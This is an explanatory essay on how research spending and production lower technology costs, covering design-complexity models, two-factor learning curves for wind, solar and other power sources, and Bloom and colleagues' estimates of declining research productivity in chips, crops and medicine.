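With three connected components, the model comes close to the 20% that Wright reported for aircraft, although the model uses attempts instead of production. The total number of components does not affect the long-run exponent, so a design with thirty components eventually follows the same slope as one with ten but takes longer to reach it.

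If attempts are proportional to research effort, this equation is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = γd. Improvements become harder to find because a random change is less likely to lower the cost of a design that is already cheap. The difficulty grows fastest where each change affects many components.

### Comparing technologies

In most products, some components affect many others and some affect few. Engineers can make a component cheaper by redesigning it or by redesigning another component that affects it. The component's long-run progress depends on whichever of these redesigns affects the fewest components. The technology as a whole can improve no faster than its slowest-improving component, so McNerney and colleagues define design complexity, d*, as the number of components affected by that component's least disruptive redesign. In this general case, d* replaces d in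 the exponent.

A dominant bottleneck also makes progress uneven. In one simulated design with seven components, any change that could improve the slowest component affected four components, while the next slowest could improve through changes that affected only two. The slowest component came to make up most of the cost, which then fell in rare, large steps. In another design, four components tied for slowest, and cost fell smoothly because their separate improvements averaged out. An r estimated from ten or fifteen years of data is therefore less trustworthy for a technology with one dominant bottleneck, because the estimate depends on whether a large step occurred in those years.

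If the model is right, a forecaster should not apply a learning-by-research rate from one technology to another with a more connected design. A company might also gain more from a modular design than from a larger research budget, since lowering d* from 4 to 2 doubles r.

Some evidence supports the link between connectivity and progress. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, studied 27 fields, including batteries, wind power and medical scanners, whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. Engineers' charts of component interactions existed for only one field with a known rate of improvement, so Basnet and Magee used patents instead. They read patents that described unwanted interactions, such as liquid leaking from a capacitor and damaging nearby electronics, and chose six keywords that tended to appear in such passages. Fields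 whose patents had fewer of these keywords tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the keyword count was 0.56, so the count accounts for roughly 30% of the variation between fields.

This supports the model only moderately. A word such as "problem" can appear in a patent without referring to an interaction, as Basnet and Magee acknowledge. More seriously, they measured improvement per year rather than per unit of research effort. Their version of the model assumes that new ideas become available to every field at the same rate. If research grew faster in fields with simpler designs, the correlation would partly reflect research effort.

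The engineering explanation is still plausible. Basnet and Magee cite work by Daniel Whitney comparing microchips with high-power machines. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can largely isolate one part from another. In a high-power machine, components must match each other to transfer energy efficiently, and heat and other side effects spread between them. Limits on weight and size also lead designers to give one component several jobs. This difference would help explain why β is so low for semiconductors.

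### Assumptions behind the equations

Both the growth equation and the search model assume that the exponents stay constant. This is reasonable while engineers refine one basic design, but a new design can change d* and with it β. Such changes can be abrupt. For example, the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, rose fairly gradually from 2013 until 2020, then jumped when its developers introduced neural networks. Erdil and colleagues account for such cases by adding random jumps to the idea production function, and find that estimates of λ, β and r depend substantially on how one models the randomness.

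Exponents also change when research can improve only part of a product. Suppose a device costs $100, of which $50 is for a metal that no research can make cheaper. Halving the other costs once brings the total to $75, and halving them again brings it to $62.50, but no amount of research can bring it below $50. The same research therefore produces smaller and smaller percentage falls in cost, and r tends towards zero. Software has limits too, as Cunningham and colleagues note, because a program that already runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. An r estimated from a technology's early decades will overstate what research can do once the technology nears such a limit.

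Another assumption is that one number can represent all research effort, although laboratories use people, equipment and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues combine these inputs by weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. If a laboratory spends 60% of its budget on staff and 40% on equipment, and its staff grows by 10% a year and its equipment by 50%, its effort grows by 26% a year. The weights are correct if the laboratory buys its inputs in the cheapest combination, because each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. The weights can still change over time, especially if one input becomes scarce.

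The equations also leave out production, even though Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production gave the best forecasts of cost. McNerney and colleagues do not require the attempts in their search model to take place in a laboratory, so a factory worker who tries a new way to fit a part also makes one. Cumulative production may therefore forecast well because it tracks the total number of attempts. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* similarly treats R&D, learning by doing and economies of scale as different causes that lower cost through specific innovations.

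If research and production both generate attempts, the two should be added together before the sum is raised to a power. Doubling the research stock would then have a larger effect on cost where laboratories make most of the attempts than where factories do. Two-factor learning curves usually multiply a power of production by a power of research, so doubling research has the same percentage effect either way.

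### When effort jumps suddenly

In the invented example with an r of 2, suppose effort doubles overnight and then goes back to doubling every four years. The growth rate of efficiency immediately doubles if λ is 1 and rises by 41% if λ is 0.5. In both cases, growth gradually returns to its earlier rate, and cost settles at a quarter of what it would have been without the jump, which puts the technology four years ahead of its old schedule. This fits Jones's result that more research permanently raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. The gain takes longer to arrive when λ is lower. Four years after the jump, cost is 56% lower than it would otherwise have been if λ is 1, but only 37% lower if λ is 0.5.

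The assumption of steady growth fails in the first year. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort over that year would give an r of about 0.7, even with λ at 1 and a true r of 2, because effort had doubled and most of its benefits were still to come. If effort had stayed constant instead, its growth would be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

A λ estimated from decades of slow growth is also probably too high for a sudden expansion. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication and a shortage of talent to reduce the benefit if a field tries to double its research within a year, but to matter less if it expands gradually. The search model omits this effect because it depends only on the number of attempts, so a thousand attempts in a week achieve as much as a thousand in ten years. In practice, if two teams redesign overlapping sets of components at the same time, their company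 may be able to use only one of the results.

Inputs also do not usually all jump together. If the laboratory with 60% of its spending on staff quadruples its equipment but hires nobody, its effort rises by 74%, provided the elasticities still equal the old spending shares. Its effort does not rise at all if every experiment needs a technician and all the technicians are already busy.

The value of β is safer to rely on at first, because it depends on how far the technology has already advanced, which a larger budget does not change immediately. But a large enough budget increase soon takes the technology to efficiency levels outside the range of past data, where using the old β is also an extrapolation.

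## Regressions: separating research from production in energy technologies

Energy economists have tried to separate the effects of research and production by fitting a single equation to both. Kouvaritakis, Soria and Isoard proposed this two-factor learning curve in 2000 for use in energy models:

log c = a + b·log RD + k·log Cap

Here c is unit cost, RD is cumulative research spending, Cap is cumulative installed capacity and a is a constant. The exponents b and k are elasticities, and both should be negative. The learning-by-research rate is 1 − 2^b with Cap held fixed, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^k with RD held fixed.

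Most published estimates agree that both exponents are negative. They disagree widely about the size of the research effect.

### Twelve ways to generate electricity

Jamasb used the equation to compare twelve generating technologies. His data came from the database behind POLES, a simulation model of the world energy system. They cover costs, worldwide capacity and estimated research spending by governments and companies. He added up research spending without a lag or depreciation. The longest series run from 1980 to 2001, but the offshore wind series has only eight yearly points. He split the gas turbine series at 1990, about when Britain began opening its electricity market to competition and installations started rising rapidly.

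People also install more of a technology when it gets cheaper, so Jamasb added an equation in which capacity depends on cost and on time, T:

log Cap = μ + w·log c + χ·log T

Jamasb estimated the two equations together for eight of the thirteen series. For the other five, he used the cost equation alone because estimating both together gave no acceptable result. The table shows the fall in cost for each doubling, grouped by the stage of development he assigned to each technology.

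| Stage | Technology | Doubling capacity | Doubling research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | Supercritical coal | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Mature | Conventional coal | 12.4% | 1.3% |
| Mature | Lignite | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| Mature | Gas turbines, 1990–98 | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Mature | Large hydropower | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Reviving | Gas turbines, 1980–89 | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| Reviving | Combined heat and power | 0.2% | 8.9% |
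| Reviving | Small hydropower | 0.5% | 20.6% |
| Evolving | Nuclear power | 37.6% | 23.8% |
| Evolving | Waste to electricity | 41.5% | 43.7% |
| Evolving | Onshore wind | 13.1% | 26.8% |
| Emerging | Solar thermal power | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| Emerging | Offshore wind | 1.0% | 4.9% |

For onshore wind, doubling capacity reduces cost to 86.9% of its original level, and doubling the research stock reduces it to 73.2%. Doubling both reduces it to 63.6% (0.869 × 0.732), a fall of 36%. But the two rarely double together. If capacity doubles while the research stock grows by 10%, cost falls by 17%.

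The research rate is higher than the capacity rate in ten of the thirteen series. Jamasb concludes that learning by doing is not the dominant source of progress at any stage of development. His figures for mature technologies do not really support this, because their capacity rate averages 5.2% and their research rate 2.8%. Neither research rate for non-lignite coal plants is statistically significant.

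A higher rate per doubling also does not make research better value, because doubling research and doubling capacity cost different amounts. At the average values in Jamasb's data, doubling onshore wind capacity meant installing 2,913 megawatts at $2,094 a kilowatt, or about $6.1 billion, while doubling the research stock cost $7.1 billion. Each dollar spent on research therefore cut costs by a percentage about 1.8 times as large as a dollar spent on capacity, but the turbines also produced electricity that their owners could sell. For nuclear power, doubling capacity would have cost about $1,000 billion and doubling research about $100 billion.

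Some of the rates are hard to believe. Nuclear electricity has become more expensive over the industry's history, yet nuclear power has one of the highest learning rates in the table. The series starts in 1989, after the industry had built most of its reactors, so the rate for a full doubling is an extrapolation from much smaller growth. The rates for gas turbines also changed abruptly. From the previous decade's data, a forecaster in 1990 would have expected each doubling of research to cut cost by 17.7%, but the estimate for the following years is 2.4%.

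Jamasb also asked whether a government could replace deployment with research, and found little scope for this in most technologies. The calculation is flawed because it multiplies the ratio of the two exponents by the ratio of capacity to research spending, so the answer changes if one measures capacity in kilowatts instead of megawatts. The usual measure, the elasticity of substitution, always equals one in an equation that multiplies a power of research by a power of capacity. The two-factor curve has this form, so it cannot be used to test how easily research can replace deployment. *A two-factor learning model for private sector industrial firms* (Boucher, 2021) proposes a different equation for the choice between research and capacity within companies.

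### Estimates for wind and solar power

Ten or fifteen years of wind industry records from one country provide too few data points for a reliable estimate. Klaassen, Miketa and colleagues (2003), in *Public R&D and Innovation*, therefore combined wind-farm data from Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom, for a total of 34 observations. They let the constant a vary by country to reflect differences in prices and building rules, but assumed that b and k were the same in all three. Cost fell by 5.4% with each doubling of capacity and by 12.6% with each doubling of the research stock. The 95% confidence interval for the research rate, calculated from their reported figures, is about 1% to 23%.

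A test of whether the three countries shared the same exponents found no significant difference, but with so few observations it could easily have missed a large one. The history of the research programmes suggests that the same spending achieved more in some countries than in others. Germany's early programme spent heavily on very large turbines and failed, while Danish research helped produce reliable small ones. British research mostly supported turbines above 3 megawatts, although the country's subsidies went to turbines of 300 to 750 kilowatts. The equation gives a dollar spent on any of these projects the same weight.

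More than 95% of the turbines installed in the United Kingdom were imported, mostly from Denmark. Danish research may therefore have reduced British costs, but the equation links British costs only to British research. Klaassen and colleagues also had no national figures for company research. Global estimates suggest that companies spent about 75% more than governments on wind research between 1974 and 1999, so the 12.6% may include savings from company research.

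Kobos, Erickson and Drennen (2006), in *Technological learning and renewable energy costs*, used worldwide data instead. For wind from 1981 to 1997, they estimated a learning rate of 14.2% and a learning-by-research rate of 18.0%. For solar panels from 1975 to 2000, the learning rate was 18.4% and the learning-by-research rate was 14.3%. They also projected that wind power would reach a cost of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2009 if research grew by 2.8% a year, in 2007 if it grew by 5%, and in 2006 if it grew by 10%.

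These results depend heavily on the lag and depreciation rate used to calculate the knowledge stock. Kobos and colleagues tried 17 combinations for wind, and the learning-by-research rate ranged from 4.9% to 25.7%. All 17 equations explained between 93.9% and 94.9% of the variation in cost, so they could hardly use the quality of the fit to choose between these rates. Even in their preferred version, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 39% fall in cost per doubling of research to a 10% rise. For solar panels, only one of 13 combinations passed all their statistical tests. With a five-year lag, each doubling of solar capacity appeared to raise cost by 16%.

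Miketa and Schrattenholzer could not get stable estimates of both exponents, so they fixed the learning-by-research rate at 10% for wind and solar and estimated only the learning rate, a solution they took from Kouvaritakis and colleagues. Later papers list this 10% alongside estimated rates, which makes the evidence look more consistent than it is. The table below shows published rates, including two sets by Criqui and colleagues that Kobos and colleagues cite. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

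| Technology | Study | Doubling capacity | Doubling research | Doubling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Kouvaritakis and colleagues | 16% | 7% | 22% |
| Wind | Criqui and colleagues | 16.4% | 4.4% | 20% |
| Wind | Miketa and Schrattenholzer | 9.7% | 10% (assumed) | 19% |
| Wind | Klaassen and colleagues | 5.4% | 12.6% | 17% |
| Wind | Kobos and colleagues | 14.2% | 18.0% | 30% |
| Onshore wind | Jamasb | 13.1% | 26.8% | 36% |
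| Solar panels | Kouvaritakis and colleagues | 25% | 10% | 33% |
| Solar panels | Criqui and colleagues, version 1 | 16.6% | 36.0% | 47% |
| Solar panels | Criqui and colleagues, version 2 | 25.0% | 9.0% | 32% |
| Solar panels | Miketa and Schrattenholzer | 17.5% | 10% (assumed) | 26% |
| Solar panels | Kobos and colleagues | 18.4% | 14.3% | 30% |

For wind, the highest research rate is six times the lowest, while the highest combined effect is only about twice the lowest. Some of the variation comes from differences in the data, since Klaassen and colleagues measured the cost of whole wind farms, including foundations and grid connections. But most of these studies had trouble separating the effect of research on cost from the effect of capacity.

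### Why the two effects are hard to separate

Research and capacity tend to grow together. Suppose that whenever capacity grows by 1%, the research stock grows by m%:

log RD = n + m·log Cap

Substituting this into the two-factor curve gives

log c = (a + b·n) + (k + b·m)·log Cap

Research no longer appears in the equation, so we can estimate the sum k + b·m from the data, but not k and b separately. Statisticians call this collinearity.

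Suppose m is 0.5 and k + b·m is −0.25 in the data. Each doubling of capacity then goes with a 41% rise in the research stock and a 16% fall in cost. Any of the following pairs of k and b fits the data perfectly.

| k | b | Fall in cost if both grow as before | Fall if only capacity doubles | Fall if only research doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 0% |
| −0.15 | −0.2 | 16% | 10% | 13% |
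| −0.05 | −0.4 | 16% | 3% | 24% |

The data cannot determine which row is right. A forecaster who expects research and capacity to keep growing in the same proportion can use any of them, but a government that wants to know what a larger research budget would do needs the right one.

A one-factor learning curve exaggerates the effect of production because its exponent, k + b·m, includes the contribution of research. For onshore wind, Jamasb estimates a learning rate of 15.7% when research is left out and 13.1% when it is included. For solar thermal power, the rate falls from 22.5% to 2.2%. This second drop is suspiciously large. With the exponents he reports, the research stock would have had to grow about four times as fast as capacity to explain it, yet the period followed steep cuts in American energy research. He estimated some of his curves by different methods, which may explain part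 of the gap.

Real data are never perfectly collinear, so a regression can still produce separate estimates, but they depend on the few years when research and capacity grew at different speeds and on any errors in the data for those years. In the preferred wind equation of Kobos and colleagues, capacity accounts for 83% of the variation in the research stock. This makes the margin of error on each exponent about 2.4 times as wide as it would be if the two were unrelated, compared with about three times as wide in their solar equation.

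Despite these problems, there is a good case for including research, because it still affects the estimate from a one-factor curve that leaves it out. *Empirical challenges in the use of learning curves* (Söderholm and Sundqvist, 2007) examines how such choices of model and method affect estimates for power generation. An uncertain estimate of k is less misleading than a precise estimate of k + b·m that readers mistake for k, but it helps a policymaker only if the study also reports the uncertainty.

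### A decade when research and markets diverged

The most direct way to reduce collinearity is to find a period when research and production stopped growing together. This happened in energy after 2000, when markets for wind and solar power grew very quickly but public research budgets rose only modestly. Bettencourt, Trancik and Kaur (2012), in *Determinants of the Pace of Global Innovation in Energy Technologies*, used a database of about 73,000 energy patents filed between 1970 and 2009 to study why patenting rose sharply in this period. Between 2004 and 2009, patents grew by 13% a year for solar power and 19% for wind.

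Their model has the same form as a two-factor learning curve, with cumulative patents P in place of cost:

P = P₀ × R^α × C^β

R is cumulative public research funding and C is cumulative production, which stands in for all the private investment that grows with a market. P₀ is a constant. The growth rate of patents equals α times the growth rate of R plus β times the growth rate of C.

Public research alone could not explain the growth in cumulative patents. When yearly spending is nearly flat, the research stock grows by a smaller percentage each year. With a fixed α, the growth of cumulative patents should slow in the same way, but it sped up. Adding production resolved this mismatch, and the full model accounts for more than 98% of the variation in cumulative patents for solar and wind power worldwide and for coal in the United States. Patents responded more strongly to production than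 to public research for solar and coal, while the two exponents were similar for wind.

Cumulative totals nearly always rise, so a good fit between them is weak evidence. Bettencourt and colleagues therefore also fitted the model to growth rates. They conclude that public research and growing markets increase each other's effect, which is plausible but also follows automatically from multiplying R by C. For wind, the best fit came from matching patents with production three or four years later. Companies may have filed patents to prepare for large wind farms they were already planning, in which case production did not cause the patents in any simple way.

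The study measures inventions rather than costs, so α is not a learning-by-research rate. But the study does show a problem with interpreting k in cost studies that include only public research spending. If production is a proxy for companies' own research, part of what those studies call learning by doing is learning by research.

### Lower costs also increase deployment

Suppose wind turbines become cheaper because the price of steel falls. Developers then build more wind farms, and high capacity is correlated with low cost in a regression, even if nobody has learned anything from building turbines. Cost can also affect research budgets, because governments may put more money into a technology that is starting to look competitive.

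Jamasb's second equation was meant to deal with this. Its exponent w measures how strongly capacity responds to cost. For onshore wind it is −3.46, so a 1% fall in cost goes with about 3.5% more capacity. Estimating the two equations together can separate the effect of capacity on cost from the effect of cost on capacity, but only with an instrument, meaning a variable that changes capacity and affects cost only through that change. A new subsidy might qualify, because it leads developers to build more turbines without directly making the turbines cheaper.

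Jamasb used time and the cumulative number of patents as instruments. Neither is convincing, because many patented inventions reduce cost directly, and over time materials get cheaper and electronics improve whether or not anyone installs more capacity. The estimate of w for combined heat and power, −26, also suggests that the method did not work well, since it means that a 1% fall in cost would go with 26% more capacity.

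Subsidies offer a better test. From the early 1990s, German law required electricity companies to buy wind power for at least 90% of the average price consumers paid, which made wind farms profitable before they could compete without support. In a 2007 study of wind power, Söderholm and Klaassen used differences in such policies between four European countries and found that falling costs increased capacity. Subsidies are not completely independent of cost either, since a government may be more willing to support a technology that is getting cheaper. Wartime orders for weapons are less likely to depend on cost in this way.

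### Steady progress that looks like learning

A technology can also get cheaper for reasons unrelated to its own research or production. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that researchers who fit a learning curve will wrongly count this outside progress as learning.

Suppose the cost of a machine falls by 4% a year because its electronics get cheaper, and that neither building more machines nor researching them has any effect. If cumulative production grows by 20% a year, a one-factor learning curve will fit the data perfectly and give a learning rate of 14%. In general, if outside progress lowers cost at a rate h and production grows at a rate g, the estimated exponent is the true exponent k minus h/g. Lower prices also raise sales, so outside progress by itself tends to make production grow as cost falls.

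The same error affects estimates for research. If the research stock in this example grows by 5% a year, a curve with research as its only explanatory variable gives a learning-by-research rate of 44%, although the true rate is zero. This rate is higher than the one for production because the research stock doubled fewer times over the same period. Research stocks have often grown more slowly than capacity, which may be one reason estimated learning-by-research rates tend to be higher than learning rates.

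Adding a time trend to the cost equation can capture the outside progress only if production or research grew unevenly, because under steady growth a learning curve looks the same as a trend over time. Jamasb included time in the equation for capacity but not in the one for cost, so his cost equation still attributes outside progress to research and capacity.

Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law has forecast costs well, which is a good reason to use it for business-as-usual forecasts. Nordhaus's argument does not contradict this, because outside progress that has continued for thirty years may well continue for ten more. Attributing that progress to production matters when a government uses the curve to decide what to fund. With the invented machine above, a government following the model would subsidise production to lower a price that would fall by 4% a year anyway. According to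 *A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies*, analysts often use such curves uncritically both to forecast the growth of renewable power and to justify public spending on it, even though some causes of falling costs are unrelated to current output.

### Short records and discarded results

Two quantities that both change steadily over time will be strongly correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other. Installed wind capacity and the number of websites both rose through the 1990s. A regression of turbine cost on websites would fit those years very well. Jamasb acknowledges that his results could be spurious for this reason and that a good fit can overstate the relationship.

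The standard safeguard is to compare yearly changes instead of totals. If research lowers cost, cost should fall faster than usual after years in which the research stock grew faster than usual. This is a much harder test because it removes the shared trend, and energy data are rarely good enough for it. Jamasb's offshore wind equation has three unknowns and only eight observations, so a single unusual wind farm could change its result. In a 2015 review summarised by Ouassou and colleagues, Rubin and colleagues concluded that R&D can significantly reduce costs at every stage of a technology's development. They also noted that most analysts still use one-factor curves because they lack the data for more elaborate ones.

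With so little data, an estimate often comes out with the wrong sign, as if research made a technology more expensive. Klaassen and colleagues report that earlier studies of single countries often had this problem, especially in their estimates for research. In a 1999 study of American wind turbines, Cory and colleagues at first found that cost rose with the number of turbines, and got a plausible result only after splitting the data into two periods. Jamasb removed the time variable when its coefficient had the wrong sign or was insignificant, and switched to a simpler model when the results for research or capacity were unacceptable.

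Discarding positive exponents biases the published learning-by-research rates upwards. Suppose research has no effect on a technology's cost, and chance errors in the estimated exponent have a standard deviation of 0.2, about the margin of error in the wind equation of Kobos and colleagues. Half of the estimates will be negative. If analysts publish only those, the published exponents will average −0.16, a learning-by-research rate of about 10%. Every published estimate would wrongly imply that research lowers costs.

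Research seldom makes a product of fixed quality more expensive, so economists can reasonably argue for discarding a positive exponent as probably the result of bad data or a missing variable. But rejecting estimates for this reason assumes part of the answer, and economists who do it should say so. Miketa and Schrattenholzer, for example, fixed the research rate at 10%, labelled it as fixed and tested how their results changed with other values.

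## Long-run comparisons: Moore's law, crops, medicine and patent studies

Energy economists had too few years of data to separate the effects of research and production reliably. Growth economists have taken the simpler approach of leaving production out and comparing decades of research effort with decades of progress. Bloom and colleagues did this for computer chips, crops, medicine and the US economy. Research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it, fell in almost every case. The estimated rate of decline depends on which researchers one counts, and critics have disputed whether a decline means ideas are getting harder to find.

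### Research on computer chips

Bloom and colleagues built their own series for R&D on fitting more transistors onto a chip, because no statistical office records what companies spend on it. Their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) explains that they collected the R&D spending of more than 35 multinationals and used patents to decide how much of it to count. If 20% of a conglomerate's patents were for semiconductors, they counted 20% of its R&D, while specialists such as Intel were counted in full. Measured in effective researchers, the total rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

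Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. As continuously compounded rates, the two trends are

growth in transistors per chip = ln 2 / 2 = 0.35, or 35% a year

growth in research effort = ln 18 / 43 = 0.067, or about 7% a year

Progress was steady while research effort grew by 7% a year, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year, halving every ten years. Dividing this rate of decline by the technology's growth rate of 35% a year gives the exponent β, 0.2. The returns to research effort, r, are the inverse of β, 5. Each doubling of research effort was thus accompanied by five doublings of the number of transistors, a 32-fold increase.

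If the price of a chip had stayed the same, the cost per transistor would have fallen by 97% with each doubling of research effort. In the published estimates for wind power, doubling research lowers cost by 4% to 27%. This comparison overstates the effect of research on chips, because the wind studies hold production fixed and the chip calculation does not. The chip figure therefore includes gains from larger factories and from what workers learned by making billions of chips. If only half the progress came from research, r would be 2.5.

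A transistor count also doesn't measure cost, so Bloom and colleagues tried a second measure, the productivity of the American semiconductor industry, meaning its output relative to all its inputs. This is closer to the inverse of unit cost. In the versions they report in the appendix, β is 0.3, which makes r about 3.

### Which companies' research to count

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the 18-fold rise in research effort includes a lot of research unrelated to packing transistors more densely. Only about 10% of Intel's patents in the 2010s were for semiconductors. In a narrower count, Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's R&D by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, and effort rose only 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues would lower this further, because semiconductor patents also cover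 solar cells and sensors. If the number of such uses doubled, the relevant effort rose 4-fold.

Bloom and colleagues' estimate of the rise has also changed. A blog post about their first draft, Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016), quotes a 25-fold rise, and in a January 2017 draft they put it at 75-fold. The table shows what each count implies, with the same 43 years and 35% growth in transistors.

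| Count of research effort | Rise in effort | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count, halved for other uses of semiconductors | 4-fold | 3.2% | 11 |
| Narrow count | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| Published main count | 18-fold | 6.7% | 5.2 |
| 2016 draft | 25-fold | 7.5% | 4.6 |
| January 2017 draft | 75-fold | 10.0% | 3.5 |

The narrow count and the 2017 draft differ by a factor of nine in the rise in effort but only by a factor of two in r, because r depends on the logarithm of the rise. An analyst can therefore badly misjudge the amount of research and still get a usable r, as long as effort grew a lot. The narrow count may leave out too much, because it probably misses research on manufacturing methods that companies keep secret.

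### Crops and medicine

For crops, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the average US yield per acre, smoothed to reduce the effect of bad weather. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Measuring research effort took more guesswork, because the surveys behind the private spending figures show how companies divided seed research among the crops in only eight years between 1960 and 2001. They filled the gaps between those years by linear interpolation. For each crop, they made one count that includes only research on more productive plants and another that adds research on protecting crops from pests and disease.

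The estimates in the table come from the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues. The last column is 1/β.

| Field | Measure of progress | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybeans | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
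| Wheat | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Cotton | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.4 at the higher β |
| US economy | Productivity | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |

On a steady path, each doubling of corn research would accompany an increase in yield of only 10% to 17%. Cotton is the exception to the general decline in research productivity, because its productivity rose when research on crop protection is included. Its β is therefore negative, and no sensible value of r corresponds to it.

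The choice of which research to count matters more for crops than for chips. For American agriculture as a whole, the appendix gives a β of about 1.5 using American research and about 2.7 using research worldwide. The difference between 1.5 and corn's 7.2 would completely change a forecast, and there is no obvious way to decide which is right. American farmers benefit from foreign plant breeding, but a corn breeder in Iowa gets little from Australian research on sheep.

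Medical research has no β, because Bloom and colleagues measured progress against a disease by the years of life saved. They used years because life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years rather than a steady percentage. β compares percentage growth rates, so here it would depend on the units. The results also depend on how effort is measured. For cancer as a whole, research productivity fell by an average of 0.6% a year between 1975 and 2006 if effort is measured by scientific articles, and by 5.7% a year if it is measured by clinical trials. Productivity would halve in 116 years at the first rate and in 12 at the second. Cancer research productivity rose for about a decade after 1975 before it began to fall.

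Drug approvals are easier to count, though a minor drug counts as much as a major one. American drug companies increased their research effort 9-fold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. By 2007, approvals per effective researcher had fallen by a factor of 11. After several good years, the fall since 1970 was only a factor of 5 by 2014. A long-run trend estimated from this series would therefore be very different depending on whether the data ended in 2007 or 2014.

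### Percentages and absolute gains

Guzey and colleagues object mainly to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. Under that definition, a constant flow of ideas produces constant percentage growth. One could equally assume that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The yearly increase in transistors per chip was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971, while the number of researchers was 18 times larger, so under the second definition research productivity in chips rose about 64,000-fold. According to a similar comment on the first draft, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, it is hardly surprising that after about 25 doublings the next one takes 25 times as many researchers as the first, since it adds tens of millions of times the original density.

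Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, so they study exponential growth, the kind that has raised living standards for more than a century. They added that if a technology improves by only a fixed amount a year while research on it grows exponentially, this strengthens their case that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

The estimates of β settle most of this dispute. When β is 1, a constant research effort adds the same number of transistors or bushels every year. When β is below 1, it adds more each year, even though the percentage gain shrinks. β is 0.2 for chips, so each researcher adds far more transistors than their predecessors did, as Guzey and colleagues argue. But β is well above 1 for corn, soybeans and wheat, so each crop researcher achieves less than their predecessors in both absolute and percentage terms.

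Counting research more broadly weakens this conclusion. In a simplified example from Clancy's review, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Yield growth therefore slowed from 1.5% to 1.0% a year, which is what a β of 1 would produce.

Cost forecasters can mostly ignore the argument about units, because r and learning rates compare percentages and so don't depend on what one calls an idea. Quality that the chosen measure misses is a bigger concern. Clancy reports Henry Kressel's view that transistor density is a poor summary of progress in chips, since much research now aims to save energy or improve other features. If so, the chip calculation includes the cost of this research but not its results, and r is too low.

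### Whether researchers have become less able

If the average chip researcher is less talented than in 1971, an 18-fold rise in the number of researchers overstates the growth of effort. Guzey and colleagues suppose that the typical researcher fell from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th as the best people moved into software. They estimate that this would reduce ideas per researcher by three-quarters, enough to cancel the 4-fold rise that remained after their other adjustments. The estimate is a large extrapolation from studies of mathematically gifted children, in which the most gifted were about six times as likely to obtain a patent later in life as those slightly below them.

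Guzey and colleagues also halve the count because large old companies may have become slow and bureaucratic. This adjustment is a mistake when forecasting costs, because a company still has to spend the money even if bureaucracy makes its research less productive. Guzey and colleagues wanted to show that a few plausible assumptions could overturn the result, and do not believe that chip research failed to grow. In reply, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really thinks the world had as much talent working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

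Dividing spending by a wage already corrects for part of any decline in ability. But Bloom and colleagues use the average earnings of graduates, and the average graduate has probably become less able as more people have gone to college.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, have better evidence on this question. They looked at Americans who moved between research and other graduate jobs. Researchers who left had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. The share of the workforce in research has tripled since the 1960s, bringing in many more of these people. They estimate from a model that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because college education expanded.

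A 49% fall in ability over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. If chip research followed the national average, its effort grew by 5.6% a year instead of 6.8%, and r was 6.2 instead of 5.1. Bloom and colleagues got almost the same result when they tried two faster-growing wage series, with effort growing by 5.6% or 5.8% a year. The correction is small for chips because their research grew quickly. It matters much more for the whole economy, where Ekerdt and Wu find that it raises the predicted long-run growth rate by a factor of 1.85. They also expect the decline in ability to end once the share of people in research stops rising, so using an r that ignores the decline will predict too little improvement in later years.

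### Harder to find or harder to sell

Bloom and colleagues also studied listed American companies, using sales as one measure of progress. Among 469 companies with data for three decades, the number of effective researchers rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2. Clancy reports that other economists found similar declines among companies in China and Germany. But sales are only an indirect measure of technology, because a company can sell more by entering a larger market, and a good invention may fail to raise sales if a rival has a better one.

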